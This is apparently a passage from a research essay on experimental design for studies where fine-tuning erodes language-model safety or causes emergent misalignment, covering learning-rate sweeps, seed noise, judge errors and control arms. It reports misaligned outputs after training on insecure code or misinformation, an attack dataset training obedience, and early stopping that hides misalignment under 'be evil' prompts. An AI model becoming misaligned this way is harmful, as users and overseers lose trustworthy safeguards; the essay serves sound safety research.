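where ΔWₘ is the change that one training step on z would make to weight matrix m. A high score means that the example pushes the model more towards danger than towards safety. The cosine ignores the size of the push, which matters because very short answers produce large gradients without being especially harmful. When Wang and colleagues trained on the 1,000 or so shortest answers in Dolly, averaging three tokens, the harmful-answer rate was only 1.82%.

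In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned for ten epochs on each of five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, ordered from the highest scores to the lowest. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the harmful-answer rates were 71.27%, 29.45%, 10.18%, 7.27% and 2.55%. The groups act as controls for each other because all the examples come from the same harmless dataset and every run has the same number of steps. The rates fell in the predicted order in ten of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. Most rival scores, including a 2025 outlier-detection score by Guan and colleagues, rarely or never produced the predicted order.

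Wang and colleagues then repeated the Qwen and Dolly experiment at other learning rates. The five groups kept the same order at every rate, but the level of harm varied greatly. At 0.00001, the highest-risk group reached only 13.9%, so the difference between the highest and lowest groups was at most 13.9 points, compared with 68.7 points at the higher rate.

The choice of examples affected safety at every learning rate in the sweep, so the learning rate can't explain away the ranking. But the size of the effect varies across the sweep, and quoting the 68.7 points without the learning rate would badly mislead a developer who trains at 0.00001. The sweep covers one model and one dataset. The score also picks out risky examples without identifying a feature that a person could recognise, so the result is stronger evidence that the data matters than of what in the data matters.

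### Tuning only one arm

A learning-rate sweep, like an attacker's search for the worst settings, supports a claim about the effect of the training data's content only if every arm gets it. In the running example, a treated model tuned to a learning rate of 0.00005 would reach 78%, while a control left at a default of 0.00002 would reach 28%. The content would appear to have an effect of 50 points, although the two arms never differ by more than 12 points at the same learning rate.

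Many papers have proposed variants of LoRA and reported that they beat the original method. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten LoRA methods, searching thoroughly for the best settings for each, and found that the original often matched or beat its successors. It concluded that "improper learning rates" had created a false sense of progress.

The same learning rate can produce different amounts of training when the training methods differ. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tested eight learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. At the lowest rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on school mathematics problems, against 52.82 for ordinary LoRA. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger, so at that rate it was already learning while ordinary LoRA had barely begun. Over the whole sweep, ordinary LoRA had a higher best score than most of the variants.

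Unequal tuning can involve choices other than the learning rate. SQSD scores are computed from a checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues normally used the one most sensitive to the danger direction. When that checkpoint didn't rank the groups consistently, they sometimes used the third or fourth most sensitive instead. They don't describe making a similar adjustment for the competing scores, so the comparison may favor SQSD. Their learning-rate sweep doesn't have this problem because it used the most sensitive checkpoint.

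### Matching the arms on a result of training

The training data affects training loss, weight change and the coherence of the answers, so matching the arms on any of these can hide part of the data's effect.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, chose a learning rate for each combination of model and dataset to keep the model's answers coherent. This suited their purpose of building a monitor that detects misalignment during training, but it would be a poor basis for ranking the datasets. Suppose that in the running example the suspect data makes the model ramble at a learning rate of 0.00002, so the researchers lower the rate to 0.00001 in that arm only. They would then compare 14% in the treated model with 28% in the control and conclude that the suspect data is safer than harmless data.

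Matching runs on an outcome of training can still be informative as a second comparison. Nghiem and colleagues measured how far training had moved each model's internal activations along a main axis of change. Two Llama runs had moved almost equally far, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the one trained on subtle misinformation 29.2%, so the amount of movement along that axis can't explain the difference. The 25.2-point gap isn't necessarily the full effect of content, because the axis is closely tied to harmlessness and helpfulness, and holding it constant may remove some of the harm that the misinformation caused. The two datasets also differ in format.

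### Does a safe low dose make the effect an artefact?

Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment "an avoidable training artifact". The practical case for this description is that if a model has learned 93% of its task before any misalignment appears, the remaining training steps add a lot of risk for little benefit. Kim and colleagues' results on Dolly support the same view. If a harm disappears at settings that work just as well, reports based on poorly chosen settings exaggerate the danger that a careful developer faces.

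If the treated model and the control both collapsed at high doses and neither changed at low ones, the harm would depend on the amount of training and not on its content.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained their secure-code models for as many steps as their insecure-code models, and the effect they report is the difference in misalignment between the two. If overtraining alone caused the misalignment, the secure-code models would have become just as misaligned and there would have been no difference. Both insecure code and enough training on it seem to be necessary. Needing enough training doesn't make the effect an artefact, just as a poisoning isn't an artefact because a smaller dose would have been safe. Epidemiologists usually count a rise in harm with dose as evidence for a cause.

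Researchers designed the identity-shift data in Kim and colleagues' study as an attack, and its examples train the model to be an absolutely obedient agent. Better training settings still cut the harmful-answer rate from 45.77% to zero. An effect can therefore disappear at a low dose without being an artefact.

Training a model less may also hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their early-stopped models with hostile system prompts, such as instructions to be evil. With these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, much closer to the fully trained model (52–53%) than to the secure-code model (21–27%). When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained model and 36% for the secure-code model. Early stopping seems to have prevented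 most of the misalignment in DeepSeek but mainly hidden it in Qwen.

The training that caused the harm was not extreme either. The open models were trained on each example once, and GPT-4o became misaligned at the default learning rate. Avoiding most of the effect in GPT-4o required lowering the learning rate 33-fold, which few customers would think to try unless they already knew about the risk.

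The insecure-code results can therefore fairly be called avoidable, at least for some models, but not an artefact. An artefact is an effect that an equally trained control shares, or one that disappears when the measurement improves. Developers can reduce the risk by using a low dose of training that is safe, but the existence of such a dose doesn't refute the claim that the content of the training data causes the safety loss at doses where the two arms differ.

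## Chance variation and judge error

The 40% and 28% in the running example are estimates. If the researchers retrained both models on the same data with the same settings, retested them and scored the new answers, they would get somewhat different figures. Part of the 12-point gap might therefore be due to chance. Another part might come from the judge, if it makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

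### Four sources of spread

| Source | What changes on a repeat | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The order of the examples and the adapter's starting values | More training runs per arm |
| Sampled answers | The words the model happens to pick | More answers per prompt |
| Test prompts | Which requests the test contains | More prompts |
| Judge | The label on the same answer | Repeated judging, but only for the random part |

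Variation from the training seed takes the most compute to measure, because it requires training more models. The widest spread that Fraser and colleagues found, mentioned earlier, was from 0.73 to 0.82 for Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, across five seeds with otherwise identical settings. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7 (at zero a model always picks the most probable next token, and higher temperatures add randomness), so random sampling also contributed to the spread. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, which puts the standard deviation here at roughly 4 points.

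Noise of this size was too small to cast doubt on their main result, because fine-tuning raised the rate well above the starting model's in every case. The noise matters more for the content effect, which is usually smaller.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new training sets to improve a disappointing accuracy score. They tested the effect of the seed only afterwards, by training one configuration three times and changing nothing else. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any of the differences they had been trying to explain. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, although two good runs and one bad one look more like an occasional failure than even scatter. The test measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that safety varies this much with the seed.

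The largest set of repeat runs for safety comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, and measured how often each of the 150 models failed to refuse disguised harmful requests. The order of the examples accounted for 19% of the variance in that rate (95% interval 11% to 37%), the pre-training data for 49%, and differences between pre-training runs on the same data for 32%. Differences between pre-training runs can't bias the comparison between a treated model and its control, because both start from the same weights. They are a reason to doubt, however, that a content effect found in one starting model will have the same size in another.

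Sampling makes a model's safety results vary even without any retraining. Fraser and colleagues ran their test five times on the same model and found enough variation that a researcher's conclusion could depend on which run they used. Results varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the starting models, probably because there were more requests that the fine-tuned models sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. When prompted for abuse aimed at Asian students, one Llama model scolded the user in one answer and produced racist comments in another.

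Resampling measures only the variation in the second row of the table, though researchers may be tempted to use it instead of retraining because it takes little compute. In *SHARD* (2026), a paper on a safety-training method, the researchers lacked the resources to train every model with several seeds. For two models, they kept the trained adapter fixed and sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts. The results moved by only a few points, but the paper acknowledges that resampling doesn't substitute for retraining.

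Asking the same questions many times doesn't make up for having few questions. According to Gupta and colleagues, many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. Suppose a model answers eight questions 150 times each, and the shares of misaligned answers are 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 12 and 15%. The average is 5%. If all 1,200 answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.6 points. But if the eight questions are a sample of everything users might ask, the standard error depends on the spread between questions and is about 2 points.

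### The standard error of a gap

For two arms with k training runs each, tested on the same n prompts, an approximate formula is

SE² = 2σ² ÷ k + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. It assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter.

Suppose the test in the running example has 440 prompts and σ is 4 points. With one run per arm, the seeds contribute 5.7 points and the prompts 3.2, which combine to a standard error of about 6.5 points. The 95% interval for the 12-point gap then runs from about −1 to 25, so one run per arm can't rule out that the content had no effect. With five runs per arm, the standard error falls to about 4.1 points and the interval is 4 to 20.

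Adding prompts and adding training runs reduce different parts of the standard error. Unlimited prompts would still leave a standard error of 5.7 points with one run per arm, while unlimited runs would leave one of 3.2 points with 440 prompts.

The formula somewhat overstates the error because it doesn't account for pairing. Both arms answer the same prompts, and a prompt that draws a harmful answer from one model often draws one from the other. Suppose 15% of the prompts draw a harmful answer from the treated model only, and 3% from the control only. The gap is still 12 points, but the prompts contribute 1.9 points of error instead of 3.2, and with five runs per arm the total error falls to about 3.2 points. Closely related models can overlap very heavily. When Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of one base model with the examples in a different order, the two copies' failure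 rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984, after correction for sampling noise. Two arms trained on different data will probably overlap less.

To plan a study, researchers can turn the calculation round. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the standard formula for the number of runs each arm needs to have a 90% chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the 5% level:

k ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ]²

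If σ is 4 points, detecting a 12-point gap takes three runs per arm, though four is safer because so few runs give a poor estimate of σ. Detecting a 6-point gap takes ten runs per arm, and a 3-point gap takes 38. The content effects in the two-by-two format example were 6 and 3 points, so a study of format that trains each model only once is unlikely to measure them. The formula leaves out the error from the prompts.

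Large effects don't need this much repetition. Wang and colleagues found a 68.7-point difference between their riskiest and safest groups of Dolly examples, which is more than ten times the 6.5-point standard error above. For smaller gaps, Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether running five models once each is really more useful than running one model five times.

### What judge error does to a gap

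More runs and more prompts don't correct a judge that mislabels answers. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it labels harmful, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful. Then

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Fraser and colleagues' tests include a probable false positive. A prompt asked for insults to use against a relative at dinner, and a Llama model replied with a harmless remark about the economy. The judge counted this as fulfilling the request.

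If the judge has the same error rates in both arms, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, true rates of 40% and 28% appear as 42% and 32.4%, so the 12-point gap shrinks to 9.6 points. Error rates that are the same for both conditions can hide a small effect, but they can't create a gap or reverse one as long as the judge does better than chance.

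A judge whose error rates differ between the models can do both. Suppose both models truly give harmful answers to 5% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of those answers from each model but wrongly flags 2% of the control's harmless answers and 20% of the treated model's.

- Control: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%
- Treated model: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 23.5%

The study would report a 17-point content effect for data that had no effect on safety. Adding seeds would, in a sense, make this worse, because it would narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

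If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges, estimating the error rates from answers that people have labelled. In the example, the correction gives the correct rate of 5% for both arms.

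The correction works only if researchers estimate the judge's error rates separately for each arm. If they had hand-labelled only the control's answers and used the 2% false-positive rate from those answers for both arms, the treated model's corrected rate would be 24.4%, and the false gap would grow from 17 points to 19.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge's errors reversed the ranking of two models. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known correct answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval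 then ran from −64 to +53 points. Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the judge's labels held little information about Gemma's accuracy.

A method that starts from each model's hand-labelled rate and uses the judge only to refine it did better. It put Gemma ahead, although by about 15 points instead of 4.8. This example concerns accuracy, and a safety judge may be more reliable, but the same arithmetic applies. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and weakening the claim when those rates differ.

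### How fine-tuning can change the judge's error rate

Differential error is a particular danger in fine-tuning studies because training changes how a model writes, and judges respond to style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes, such as to the style of the answer, could raise a safety judge's false-negative rate by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. If two models both gave harmful answers 40% of the time, and one model's style lowered the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 66%, the observed rates would differ by 9.6 points, which is equal to most of the content effect in the running example.

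Apologies have an especially strong influence on judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges by showing them two copies of the same answer, one with an apology and refusal added at the start. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer, and Command R tended to favor the other copy. In a more realistic test that compared answers from different models, adding the apology to one model's answers changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points.

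Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning changes the opening words of answers most. A judge may therefore rate a model that has stopped apologising as less safe than one that apologises and then gives the same harmful content. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested for this bias by asking judges which of two answers was safer, so it might be smaller when a judge labels answers one at a time.

A judge's published accuracy may not apply to the model under study, because it was measured on a different model's answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model are less accurate on others, and that many do little better than random guessing in tests with adversarial prompts.

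### One-letter answers and reversed verdicts

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* provides the clearest case of differential error after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, with four adapter settings each, for five epochs. Software can mark the answers in four of the datasets, so for those they could pick the checkpoint with the best task accuracy, which is the one a developer would be most likely to use.

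They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from four sources. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled harmful.

| Model | Before | After GSM8K (mathematics) | After Science10k | After ARC (multiple choice) | After BoolQ (true or false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.39 | 11.23 | 10.76 | 10.65 | 17.14 |
| Llama-8B | 5.11 | 6.93 | 3.62 | 6.51 | 7.78 |
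| Qwen-4B | 27.01 | 8.46 | 14.15 | 48.74 | 5.18 |
| Qwen-8B | 6.80 | 7.03 | 5.71 | 35.76 | 7.10 |

The two largest increases are in the ARC column, but these numbers alone don't show that school science questions are dangerous training data for Qwen models. The answers in ARC are single letters, and when the researchers read the outputs of a Qwen-4B model trained on ARC, they found that it mostly replied to harmful requests with single letters too. Llama Guard had labelled many of these replies unsafe. Similarly, a Llama-8B model trained on BoolQ answered "FALSE" to a request for help with hiding the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled that unsafe as well. These replies gave no harmful help, so Llama Guard was wrongly counting the models' lost ability to hold a conversation as a loss of safety.

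The same error can make a defence look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA, which adjusts the adapter after training to protect safety, appeared to cut Qwen-4B's rate on ARC from 48.74% to as little as 4.48%. It also made the Llama models' answers more coherent. If it did the same for Qwen-4B, some of the drop came from the judge having coherent sentences to label.

Most of the other changes in the table are smaller than 3 points, less than the seed noise in Fraser and colleagues' worst case. The plotted spread is across adapter settings, not seeds, so it can't show which of these small changes are real.

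The choice of test mattered as well. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B was well below its starting rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of harmful requests. The choice of judge could also reverse a trend. As Llama-1B trained for more epochs, Llama Guard flagged fewer answers as harmful, while a second judge, which checks only whether the model complied, flagged more. Both judges may be right, because a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing and still say nothing harmful. But a paper that used one test and one judge would have reported either a loss or a gain in safety, depending on the test and judge used.

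The researchers recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the answers are according to a small language model, so that readers can spot incoherent output. They also suggest matching the safety test's format to the task's. A model trained on multiple-choice questions would then be given harmful requests in that form, which is closer to how people would use it. They cite evidence that multiple-choice requests can get past a model's refusals, so this test might reveal a real loss of safety that one-letter replies to open questions would hide.

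### The same answers under different scoring rules

Researchers who study emergent misalignment also have to choose a threshold for the alignment score. In their first experiment, Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers under different judge settings. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from two models they fine-tuned on odd but harmless data, one on unpopular aesthetic tastes and the other on scatological themes.

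| Judge and rule | Aesthetic | Scatological | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single score below 30 | 3.72 | 3.15 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini, single score of 30 or below | 9.62 | 6.78 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average score | 5.88 | 4.52 | 1.36 |
| GPT-5 mini, single score below 30 | 8.02 | 5.18 | 2.84 |
| GPT-5 mini, single score of 30 or below | 12.87 | 7.18 | 5.69 |

The first model's rate ranges from 3.7% to 12.9%, although its answers never changed. The gap between the two models varies by a factor of ten, but the same model always has the higher rate.

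The boundary matters so much because judges tend to give round-number scores. For a third model, trained on a legal dataset, the rate was 42.00% if a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned and 26.87% if it didn't, so about 15% of the answers must have scored exactly 30. The probability-weighted average score described earlier gave 32.71% under either rule, because an average is rarely exactly 30. Averaging removes the boundary problem, but the result still depends on the judge. It also requires access to the judge's probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-5 mini.

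Researchers can't use a control arm from another paper, because a treated model that scored 12.9% in one study and a control that scored 3.7% in another could have given identical answers.

### Dropping incoherent answers

Studies of emergent misalignment usually discard incoherent answers, which can itself introduce bias. Fine-tuning affects which answers are coherent, so the remaining answers in the two arms may not be comparable.

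Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers, of which 100 are misaligned. The control's answers are all coherent, so its rate is 10%. Training has garbled 300 of the treated model's answers, all of them aligned. Filtering out incoherent answers raises its rate to 100 out of 700, or 14.3%, which creates a gap of 4.3 points between models that gave the same number of misaligned answers. If 60 of the 300 garbled answers had been misaligned, the treated model's rate would have been 40 out of 700, or 5.7%, and it would have looked better than the control. Drug trials face the same problem when patients drop out, because those who stay in one group may differ from those who stay in the other.

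The choice of denominator can substantially change the gap between two models' misalignment rates. In Gupta and colleagues, the aesthetic model gave 918 coherent answers out of 1,200, and 54 of those were misaligned. The scatological model gave 1,039 coherent answers out of 1,200, of which 47 were misaligned. The rates are 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers, but 4.5% and 3.9% of all answers, which shrinks the gap by more than half.

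A misalignment rate calculated over all answers makes a badly damaged model look safe, since gibberish is rarely judged misaligned. Restricting the rate to coherent answers avoids this, but it compares the arms on differently selected answers. Neither rate suits every purpose, so papers should report the number of misaligned, aligned and incoherent answers in each arm, which lets readers calculate both. If the two rates lead to different conclusions, the effect on alignment is uncertain.

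### How consistent judges are

A judge may also label the same answer differently when it is run again. Even at a temperature of zero, batching and other details of the computation introduce small differences that can change a verdict. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts on a rerun and GPT-4o changed 3.1%, while one of the Mistral models changed none. These changes mostly cancelled out, and no model's overall win rate moved by more than 0.6 points. Random inconsistency is therefore a much smaller problem for comparisons than a bias towards apologies, which pushes every verdict in the same direction.

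Newer judges aren't perfectly stable either. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports on nine frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus. They changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts under perturbations that should make no difference, such as plain repetition, a random string added to the instructions or a different order of arguments. The researchers had selected items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary test. (The same judges changed 25% to 71% of verdicts when someone argued with them, but nobody argues with the judge in a normal safety test.)

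Judges also disagree, and a high percentage of agreement can hide this. If two judges each labelled a random 5% of answers harmful, they would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) even if neither could recognise harm. Researchers therefore use measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on answers in English and in five translations. One judge, Command-A, labelled whether answers to requests for financial or other regulated advice were refusals. Its labels matched across languages 99.89% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.00. Almost none of the answers were refusals, so the judge could reach nearly 100% agreement by labelling every answer a non-refusal. With so few refusals,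 however, a few labels can lower alpha sharply, so the paper reports both figures.

The judges were more reliable on violence and crime than on regulated advice. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it. The lower reliability on advice matters for research on emergent misalignment, where models trained on bad medical or financial advice may give similar advice in the test.

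### Checking the judge in each arm

The most direct check is to have people label a sample of answers from every arm without knowing which model wrote them. Chang and colleagues did this for four models. Two of them each labelled 1,200 answers without knowing the model or seeing each other's labels, then settled their disagreements before looking at the judge's labels. The contrast their paper depended on, a difference between two correlations, was 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's. Checking the contrast itself is better than reporting the judge's overall accuracy, which could be high even if all the errors were in one arm.

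Harmful answers may be rare, so a simple random sample can contain too few of them. It is more efficient to sample separately from the answers that the judge flagged and those that it passed. In the earlier example of differential error, the judge flagged 23.5% of the treated model's answers, which would be 103 out of 440. Suppose people label 50 of those and find 10 harmful, then label 100 of the other 337 and find 1. The estimated number of harmful answers is

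103 × 10/50 + 337 × 1/100 ≈ 24

or 5.5% of the total, close to the true 5%. With 150 labels, the researchers would have discovered that most of the apparent harm was judge error. They would need to do the same for the control.

A second judge is cheaper than human labels, and EMERGE uses a panel of two. Adding a judge helps most if the judges have different weaknesses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases. The panel was less sensitive to superficial features than most single judges, but apologies still influenced it. Answers on which a panel disagrees are sensible ones to send to a person, because in *Jagged Judges* the size of the majority was the best inexpensive predictor of which verdicts would prove unstable.

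Judging each answer several times reduces random error and shows how large it is, but does nothing about consistent bias. The negative control described earlier, in which safe answers are rewritten in the treated model's style, is more informative about that bias.

Researchers can check thresholds without new answers or labels by recalculating the gap with the boundary score included and excluded, at a few nearby thresholds, and with and without the coherence filter. They should choose the main rule before seeing the results and report the others alongside it. Someone who chose the rule afterwards could have reported the gap between Gupta and colleagues' two models as either 0.6 or 5.7 points.

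## Which controls each claim needs

Few studies need every control. A study can skip most of them if the claim is only that fine-tuning can break a model's safeguards, but attributing the loss to the content of the fine-tuning data requires at least one arm that differs only in that content. The table lists the minimum controls for each claim. "Wider" marks an arm needed only for the claim that the effect holds beyond one format or one kind of content.

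| Claim | Starting model | Own answers | Harmless answers, plain format | Harmless answers, suspect format | Suspect answers, plain format | Treated model | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Yes | | | | | Yes | Fresh test of the worst model found, judge check, ability test |
| Training as such | Yes | Yes | Yes, from several datasets | | | | Learning-rate sweep, several seeds, judge check in each arm |
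| Format | | | Yes | Yes | Wider | Wider | The same |
| Content | | | Wider | Yes | Wider | Yes | The same |
| Named mechanism | Yes | | | Yes | | Yes | The same, plus a change to the mechanism and a sham change |

The possibility claim needs a fresh test because the worst score in 40 trials is probably due partly to luck. It also needs a separate test of ability. In *TamperBench*, changes in ability and changes in harmfulness had a rank correlation of only −0.39 across 48 pairings of model and attack, so neither measure can replace the other.

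The claim that fine-tuning itself reduces safety needs to be tested on several harmless datasets, because any one of them may be unusually risky or unusually safe, as Dolly and ORCA seemed to be for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### A worked example

Suppose a team suspects that fine-tuning on bad advice written as cheerful numbered lists makes a model less safe. The rates are the same as in the running example (5%, 28% and 40%), but here the 28% comes from fine-tuning on harmless answers written in the same style.

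| Training data | Harmful-answer rate | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5% | |
| The model's own answers | 7% | 2 points |
| Harmless answers, plain format | 16% | 9 points |
| Harmless answers, suspect format | 28% | 12 points |
| Bad advice, suspect format (treated model) | 40% | 12 points |

Of the 35 points of damage, 2 seem to come from the training procedure, 9 from text the model didn't write, 12 from the format and 12 from the content. The team might report that content caused 12 points, or about a third of the damage.

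The team then trains the missing arm on bad advice in plain paragraphs, and it reaches 20%. The rise from 16% to 40% can now also be measured by adding the content first, from 16% to 20%, and then the format, from 20% to 40%.

| Step | Points if format comes first | Points if content comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | 2 | 2 |
| Text the model didn't write | 9 | 9 |
| Suspect format | 12 | 20 |
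| Suspect content | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 35 | 35 |

Content adds 12 points of damage in the suspect format and 4 in the plain one, so its share of the total is either 34% or 11%. Neither share is correct, because 8 of the 12 points appear only when the content is combined with the suspect format. Averaging the two effects would give content 8 points, but no two models in the study that differ only in content are 8 points apart.

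Bad advice multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 1.3 in the plain format and by 1.7 in the suspect one, so the interaction isn't just a result of measuring in percentage points.

The content claim is still true, since bad advice did more damage than harmless advice in both formats. The team should report the content effect for each format.

### What the design costs

The design has five trained arms with five seeds each, making 25 training runs. The starting model only needs testing. This takes little compute for small models. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for comparing safety defences, trained and tested at least 63 versions of a model with 7 billion weights in about 200 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). At that rate, 25 runs would take about 80 GPU-hours or less.

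A team with less money can drop arms in this order, as long as it also drops the conclusions that depend on them.

| Arms trained | Runs with five seeds | Conclusion to drop |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 25 | None |
| All except own answers | 20 | That the training procedure itself did little damage |
| Harmless answers in both formats, and the treated model | 15 | That content does damage in other formats, and any estimate of the interaction |
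| Harmless answers in the suspect format, and the treated model | 10 | Any claim about format |
| Treated model only | 5, though one may be enough | Any claim about content |

A study that can run only one control should use the one with harmless answers in the suspect format, because it is the closest match to the treated model.

These counts are for one learning rate. Repeating everything at five rates would take 125 runs. Using five seeds at the main rate and one seed at each of the other four would take 45 runs and show roughly how the curves differ. A team that skips the sweep can draw conclusions only about the rate it used.

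Even all 25 runs can't support every number in the example. By the earlier calculation, the 95% interval for the effect of content in the suspect format is about 4 to 20 points. On the same assumptions, it is −3 to 11 for the effect of content in the plain format and −3 to 19 for the interaction. So the data would establish that content matters in the suspect format, but not that it matters less in the plain one. Detecting the 8-point interaction with 90% probability would take about 11 runs in each of the four arms it compares, even with unlimited prompts.

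### Testing a mechanism

A mechanism claim explains how the data reduces safety. To support the claim, researchers have to do more than find the proposed mechanism in the treated model. They have to change the mechanism, see whether safety changes too, and compare the result with that of a sham change that leaves the mechanism alone.

Guo and colleagues did this for gradient conflict by choosing which examples to train on. In one condition, the harmful-answer rate was 83.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples and 54.2% after fine-tuning on the 100 with the least conflict. Conflict therefore probably contributes to the damage, although their comparison of high-conflict data with other data had suggested otherwise. But the rate stayed above 52% with low-conflict examples in every condition, so most of the loss seems to have another cause. Low-conflict examples may also differ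 from random ones in length or style, which could explain part of the gap.

Ciaperoni and colleagues replaced the activations at the third-to-last layer of the model trained on harmful medical advice with the starting model's while it was writing its answers. Its urgent-care rate rose by 11.8 points (95% interval 2.2 to 20.4). The same replacement did not significantly raise the placebo model's rate, and replacing activations at an early layer had no significant effect on the treated model.

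These comparisons are sensible, but they would probably have given the same results under almost any mechanism. Only two layers of the treated model come after the replacement, so the patched model is mostly the starting model. Fine-tuning had barely changed the early layers, so swapping their activations could do little. The placebo model's urgent-care rate had not fallen, so there was nothing to repair. The experiment shows that the harmful change is present by the third-to-last layer, but not what that change is.

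### Levels of evidence

Gupta and colleagues divide evidence into three levels according to what it allows researchers to claim.

- Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate, in a stated setting and according to a stated judge.
- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has a harmful effect in realistic use, and that the effect holds across different prompts and users. If the effect is on people, the study usually has to include people.
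- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, through interventions and tests of rival explanations.

A study can find the cause of a behaviour without showing that the behaviour hurts anyone, so the levels of evidence are not cumulative. They also suit different decisions. Gupta and colleagues think behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring, further investigation or a disclosure in a model's documentation. Functional evidence strengthens the case for regulation or for restricting a model's use. They reserve causal-mechanistic evidence mainly for safety cases that must hold in conditions nobody has tested.

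A possibility claim needs only behavioural evidence from before and after training. Claims about format, content or a mechanism need the third level, which covers causes both in the training data and inside the network. These two kinds of cause are worth separating, because a team can show that bad advice in the training data does damage without knowing how. A harmful-answer rate alone isn't functional evidence, because it doesn't show that anyone could do more harm with the model's help.

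### Should precaution wait for controls?

One objection is that demanding better evidence can be dangerous. If missing a real risk does far more harm than a false alarm, it may be wise to act on weak evidence. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent.

They reply that acting on evidence and describing it have different standards. Behavioural evidence can already justify safeguards such as outside evaluation and incident reporting. They reject "describing uncertain evidence as if it were settled", which they think misdirects safety work and damages the field's credibility.

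I think this is right for broad precautions, such as declining to release a model. But a narrower precaution relies on a causal claim, and the wrong claim can lead to the wrong fix. In the worked example, replacing the bad advice with harmless advice in the same format would lower the rate from 40% to 28%, while rewriting the bad advice in plain paragraphs would lower it to 20%. A firm that had heard only that the content was to blame would probably choose the less effective fix. (Doing both would bring the rate down to 16%.)

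### Closed fine-tuning services

Researchers can run control arms without access to a model's weights. Anyone who can send the suspect dataset to a company's fine-tuning service can also send a harmless one, and collect the model's own answers through the ordinary interface. Making sure the service trains every arm the same way is harder.

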